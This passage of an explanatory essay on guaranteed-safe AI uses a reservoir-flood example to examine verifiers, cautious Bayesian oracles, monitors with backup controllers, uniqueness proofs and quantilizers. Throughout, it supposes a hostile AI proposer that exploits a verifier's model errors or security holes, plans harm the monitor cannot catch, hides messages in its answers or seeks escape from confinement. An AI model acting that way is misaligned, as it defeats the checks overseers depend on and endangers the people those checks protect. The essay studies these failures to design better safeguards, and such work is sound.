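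If the proposer knows that the rise will be 2.8 metres, it can flood the town when the verifier uses the first model. This knowledge doesn't help it against the second model, because the verifier has already checked every rise in the range, including 2.8. If the rise will be 3.2 metres, the second model is wrong too, because 3.2 is outside its range. The verifier happens to reject this plan, but it would approve one with a 3.1-metre barrier, and the town would flood.

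A model is a sound overapproximation if the range it gives always contains the true value. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes accuracy from exactness. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without giving the exact temperature, and a safety guarantee needs only accuracy.

Ranges protect against an informed proposer in a way that probabilities don't. If the model gives a 1% chance of water going over the barrier and the operator accepts 1%, a proposer with a better forecast can wait for a day when it will happen. It can't do this if the verifier assumes the worst value in the range every day. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way. The model would contain a set of ways each person might act, and the verifier would check the plan against all of them without estimating how likely each one is.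 A proposer that predicts people better than the model does would then gain nothing, as long as the set includes what people actually do.

It is hard to know that the truth is in the range. Physical limits would help, for example if the dam's gates were too small to release more than 12 a day. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a specification that forbids plans from leaving the conditions in which the model is known to be accurate. The operator could refuse any plan that takes the water below 30, because the records contain so few days with water that low. This would block a plan that makes the exposed bank collapse, even if only the proposer knew about the bank. The rule wouldn't have helped with the gravel, because the modellers had a survey of the bridge and thought they understood it.

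### The zero-day example

A range wide enough to be safe may be so wide that no plan passes. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a comment on *Davidad's bold plan for alignment*. He asked for something modest, a screen that shows which Python program is running on his computer. An AI system might submit an action that interferes with the screen through a zero-day, a security hole that the software's makers don't know about.

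Roger wondered whether the world model would have to include every zero-day, or whether people would have to formally verify all the software and hardware. If verified computers cost much more than ordinary ones, he thought this would be a clear argument against the estimate that the plan would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. In his more charitable reading, a simple model allows for a possible zero-day as soon as an action goes beyond what the model covers.

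Someone replied that the idea is for the verifier to refuse any action unless the model can rule out, with high confidence, that it uses a zero-day. Developers would also penalise such actions during training, so the system would learn to prefer simpler actions that are easier to verify. They conceded that this conflicts with getting useful work out of the system, and that nobody knows how much useful work one could ask for.

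Roger agreed that guarantees about actions are easier than guarantees about whole computers. Approving an action requires proving only that it is extremely unlikely to use a security hole, not that the computer has none. But he expected even his modest guarantee to be a long way off for AI actions that do anything useful.

In the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' abstract, Greenblatt argued that if the model can't tell a zero-day from safe code, being cautious means never running any code. And a model that can tell them apart probably needs to be nearly as intelligent as the AI system it checks.

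This is convincing for code that arrives without evidence. If the proposer has to supply a proof with the code, the checker doesn't need to be good at finding security holes. The 123 libraries that Claude verified suggest that AI systems have made such proofs much easier to produce. A cautious checker would still refuse most existing software, because it has no proof. A proposer that knew about a processor fault the proofs don't cover could also exploit it.

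### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive the range from data. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world, all of which fit the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, the others may outweigh the member who is right. If it uses the highest prediction instead, the true probability of harm can't exceed it.

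In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, so the method gives each one a prior probability and updates it on the data using Bayes' rule. The verifier ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The verifier refuses a proposed action if the chance of harm under any of the theories it kept is above the operator's threshold.

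Suppose α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept,

at every time and for every action. Because the bound covers every action at once, a proposer can't escape it by choosing the action cleverly.

The proof uses a limit on how misleading data can be. The probability that the data ever push the true theory's probability below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the true theory's probability to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, someone could make money on average by buying the share and selling it if the price rose that much.

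In the reservoir example, suppose the modellers gave a prior of 3% to the gravel theory, that the river now overflows at 17, and some unlucky gauge readings have lowered this to 0.5%, leaving 99.5% on the old limit of 20. A verifier that averages the two theories calculates a 0.5% chance of a flood from the schedule 14, 8, 8, and approves it if the operator accepts a 1% risk. For a guarantee with 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.15%. The gravel theory's 0.5% is above that, so the cautious verifier keeps the theory and refuses the schedule.

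These guarantees require the true theory to have a prior above zero. If none of the modellers' theories lets the limit at the bridge change, the bound gives no protection there. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent samples, the probability then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that fit the data best on average. But a theory that fits well on ordinary days can be badly wrong on the one day that a proposer would choose.

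The bound also applies only to the chance of harm under the true theory. If that theory gives each of 100 valleys a 1% chance of a storm, a proposer that knows the storm's path can still pick the valley the storm will hit.

Faulty records are another problem. As long as the records are correct, a theory about when harm happens and a theory about when somebody records harm make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. But with a small enough α, the verifier keeps both theories. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the verifier can then refuse the first attempt to tamper. After one successful attempt, the data would start to favour the wrong theory.

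Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a small game that lasts up to 25 rounds. In each round, an agent picks one of ten actions and receives a partly random reward. The average rewards depend on which of 1,024 hidden settings applies. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the game explodes and ends. This rule imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

Over 10,000 games, a verifier with α near zero refused almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rarely refused anything and the agent often died. For values in between, it did about as well as a verifier that averages the theories, and sometimes worse.

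Each hidden setting has a prior of 1 in 1,024, so a guarantee with 95% confidence needs an α below about 0.00005. At values that low, the verifier refuses nearly everything. Intermediate values of α were more useful, but the theorem gives no guarantee for them.

In the game, the verifier can go through all the theories. For a real river there would be far too many, and Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to estimate the probabilities and search for the cautious theory. They list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't "learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator". The theorem is about exact probabilities. A network that approximates them has errors, and the original difficulty returns because the proposer may know where those errors are.

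Greenblatt doubted that the Bayesian part of this approach adds much. He argued that a neural network already acts a little like a large collection of models, and that training several networks is roughly equivalent to drawing a few samples from the Bayesian probabilities. If five samples don't help, perhaps the verifier needs a million, but he couldn't see how it would ever allow any action if it deferred to the most cautious of a million models.

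Skalse replied that theories can differ on almost everything and still agree on what matters. A randomly chosen building almost certainly has a door and a roof, even though nobody can guess its floor plan. Similarly, a million models of the river might all predict that 10, 10, 10 keeps the town dry. Skalse had been very sceptical until he talked to Bengio. He thought the main benefit was keeping track of every plausible explanation, because neural networks often settle very confidently on a wrong one.

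Greenblatt answered that this isn't guaranteed in unfamiliar situations either, because Bayesian models that start from the same assumptions as neural networks will pick up the same false patterns. He added that if better assumptions exist, developers could build them into ordinary training. For the gravel, he seems to be right that the starting assumptions decide the matter, since they determine whether any theory includes a change at the bridge.

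### Monitors and backup controllers

A monitor can sometimes catch an error that none of the theories includes. In Skalse's example, a verifier has proved that, under a learned model of the rules, a chess program can't lose within a certain number of moves. The model may contain mistakes, and the program may be exploiting them. He would therefore compare the model's predictions with what happens on the board and shut the program down or switch to a safe mode at the first contradiction.

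Shutting down isn't always safe: Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody should disable the controller of a moving car, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. When it can no longer show this, the backup takes over.

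This would work well against the gravel. The gates open over several hours, and as the flow rises, a gauge at the bridge shows higher water than the model predicts. If the monitor detects this while the flow is still below 17, the backup can close the gates in time. Checking only a few steps ahead also reduces the worst-case margin for model error.

But the verifier relies on the checking model to decide what the backup can still rescue. Suppose the operator has no rule against low water, and a proposer that knows about the exposed bank lowers the reservoir until the bank collapses on the eleventh day. Until then, every reading matches the model, which predicts that the backup could refill the reservoir at any time. The readings first contradict the model when the wave is already on its way to the town.

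| Cause of harm | First sign that a gauge could pick up | What the backup can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Gravel under the bridge | High water at the bridge, hours before a flood | Close the gates |
| Collapse of the exposed bank | The wave | Nothing |
| Water slowly weakening an earth dam | A leak, perhaps after months | Lower the reservoir, if there is time |

A good monitor may catch most accidents, whatever their causes. But a hostile proposer that knows more about the river than the model captures can choose a plan that leads to an accident the monitor would miss. A monitor's success rate in ordinary use therefore overstates how well it would do against such a proposer, for the same reason that ordinary failure rates do.

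An operator can also let each approval expire. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This gives people time between approvals to learn about facts missing from the verifier's model, though it can't undo harm an approved plan has already set in motion.

*Myopic* training is meant to remove the motive for slow schemes instead. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, developers using this method never update the system based on outcomes beyond a set time, so training doesn't encourage elaborate plans whose benefits come later. If the set time is ten days, a proposer trained this way has less reason to plot a collapse on the eleventh day, but it also has no reason to avoid one.

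### A single correct answer

Even when the verifier works as intended, a proposer can usually choose among many plans that pass. Ammann suggests removing this choice by requiring the proposer to prove that its plan meets the requirements and that no other plan does. The proposer could then only give the one correct answer or decline, which is one bit of information. She proposed this to stop an AI system from hiding messages or other dangerous effects in the details of a solution, but it also limits what a proposer can do with knowledge of the river.

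The reservoir operator could ask for the approved schedule that earns the most, with ties going to the most even one. When electricity prices are highest on the first day, the only correct answer is 14, 8, 8, which floods the town. Proving that the answer is unique doesn't correct the model, but it does show that a proposer that didn't know about the gravel would have given the same answer.

Suppose the operator sets 1,000 tasks like this, and in ten of them the only correct answer is a false approval. When a proposer declines, the operator uses a schedule that is safe in reality.

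| Proposer | Answers given | Floods | Useful schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the model | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |
| Knows every error, wants floods | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Knows every error, wants to avoid floods | 990 | 0 | 990 |

The hostile proposer can withhold all useful work, but it can't cause an eleventh flood. That limit holds only if the proposer can't influence the tasks or the tie-breaking rule. The operator should also release every answer after the same delay, because otherwise the proposer can convey more than one bit by choosing when to answer.

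The true figure may be higher than ten in 1,000, because the highest-scoring plans tend to lie at a limit of the model, where false approvals are probably more common.

Proving uniqueness is also hard for a plan with thousands of parts, because many of them could be slightly different without making the plan worse. Ammann's fallback is to limit the entropy of the proposer's choice, meaning the average amount of information in it. Limiting the number of options is safer, because a low average still allows rare disasters. A proposer that submits the same harmless schedule 99% of the time and a disastrous one 1% of the time makes a choice with only 0.08 bits of entropy.

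*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes such a limit for an AI system that only answers questions. It assumes that the system wants to escape its confinement and that at least one possible output would eventually get it released. The system may choose only from a list of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. This works for short answers, but people have to vet every item on the list. In the reservoir example, they might well approve the schedule 14, 8, 8.

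### Choosing among a few ordinary plans

Random sampling can take the place of vetting. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple will very likely be good, even if no one has inspected any of them.

Suppose a trusted program randomly draws schedules of the kind that human operators have written for years, until the verifier has approved eight. The proposer then picks one of the eight. If 0.1% of approved schedules from this source would in fact cause a flood, the chance that the eight include such a schedule is at most 8 × 0.1%, or 0.8%. The proposer's chance of causing a flood is therefore also at most 0.8%, regardless of its knowledge or goals.

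With N draws and a false-approval rate of p, the chance of harm is at most N × p. The last column of the table below shows how much an honest proposer gains by picking the best draw, assuming the schedules' values are normally distributed.

| Draws | Information in the choice | Highest possible chance of harm | Average gain over an ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.1% | None |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.8% | 1.4 standard deviations |
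| 64 | 6 bits | 6.4% | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | About 10 bits | 100% | 3.2 standard deviations |

A thousand draws give no guarantee. If the draws are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is a false approval, and a proposer that can recognise it will find it. Eight draws provide almost half the gain with a small fraction of the risk.

This arrangement also makes ordinary testing useful again. Testing 3,000 randomly drawn schedules without finding a failure supports the 0.1% rate used in the bound, although it would provide little evidence about a proposer that writes its own plans.

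Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea in a 2016 paper on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by how useful they look, then picks at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, picking from the top 10% leads to at most 10 times the expected harm of picking from the whole base distribution, and picking from the top 1% leads to at most 100 times.

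Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the reason. If D(a) is the probability of an action a under the base distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most

D(a) / q.

The same limit applies to choosing from eight draws, with q = 1/8, because a schedule is at most eight times as likely to appear in eight draws as in one. *Explained Simply* describes taking the best of N samples as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit the harm in this way, so someone who knows only the average hidden harm under the base distribution can't do better.

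Taylor meant quantilization as a way for an AI system to make its own decisions. An untrusted proposer might ignore an instruction to quantilize, so a trusted program has to make the random choice, though the proposer can still rank the schedules. If the program picks at random from the top tenth, harm is at most ten times as likely as it would be if the program picked at random from the whole list, even if the proposer puts every harmful schedule at the top.

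The guarantee holds only if the hidden effects can't be beneficial. If they can, large benefits may cancel out large harms, making the base distribution look harmless on average, and a quantilizer might then select only the harmful plans. In the reservoir example, nothing cancels because the chance of flooding can't be negative.

In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned from human demonstrations of three simple computer tasks. In one task, a simulated hopper was supposed to move forward, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximise that reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the reward on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of the humans on one task but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including the only task that the theory covers.

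Developers have long used a related limit when training language models by reward. They penalise the model for moving away from a trusted base model, measuring the distance by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the base model to produce its outputs. A limit on this average is weaker than a limit on each action. Taking the best of eight draws gives a divergence of about 1.2. A hostile system constrained only by that average could submit plans from the harmful 0.1% about a quarter of the time, compared with 0.8% when it has to choose from eight draws.

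The base distribution may itself be untrustworthy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a base model can fail when that model only predicts what a trusted person would do. An AI system that imitates the human schedules could supply any number of them, but it may write something strange in situations its human examples don't cover. The 0.1% rate was measured on human schedules, so an operator who switched to the imitator could not rely on it.

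Human schedules can become more dangerous even if people keep writing them the same way. If gravel raises the share of false approvals among them from 0.1% to 5%, the upper bound on the chance of harm with eight draws rises from 0.8% to 40% each time. This bound doesn't depend on what the proposer knows, but calculating it requires an up-to-date rate of false approvals.

### What the limit costs

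The limit applies equally to excellent and terrible plans. If human operators would produce a particular excellent schedule once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it appears among eight draws is at most 0.08%. An operator who wanted a powerful AI system to find plans no human would think of gets almost none of that benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that limiting the amount of optimisation will reduce performance too much to justify the added safety.

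Risk also adds up when the operator repeats the choice. A new schedule every three days means about 122 a year. If each has a 0.8% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm at least once in the year is about 62%. If the operator instead picked one schedule at random each time, with no proposer, that chance would be about 11%. To keep the yearly risk below 1% with eight draws, the operator would need a false-approval rate of about 1 in 100,000. Confirming that rate by testing would take roughly 300,000 schedules without a failure.

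Repetition causes another problem when plans that are harmless one at a time do harm as a series. Suppose 10% of ordinary schedules lower the reservoir sharply, and four of these in a row would make the bank collapse. If the operator picks schedules at random, this happens in 0.01% of four-schedule periods. If a hostile proposer instead chooses from eight randomly drawn ordinary schedules each time, at least one of the eight lowers the reservoir sharply 57% of the time. The proposer can therefore choose such a schedule four times in a row in about 10.5% of periods, roughly a thousand times as often. According to MIRI, Taylor likewise found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

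The operator could avoid this by having the proposer choose only once a season. Each draw would be a complete policy that sets releases in response to rain and river levels for months ahead. Eight draws would make harm at most eight times as likely over the whole season, including harm that builds up over several weeks. But to learn the false-approval rate of such policies, the operator would have to test each one for a whole season, and 3,000 such tests would take centuries at a single dam. Most would have to run in a simulator, which would have the same errors at the bridge.
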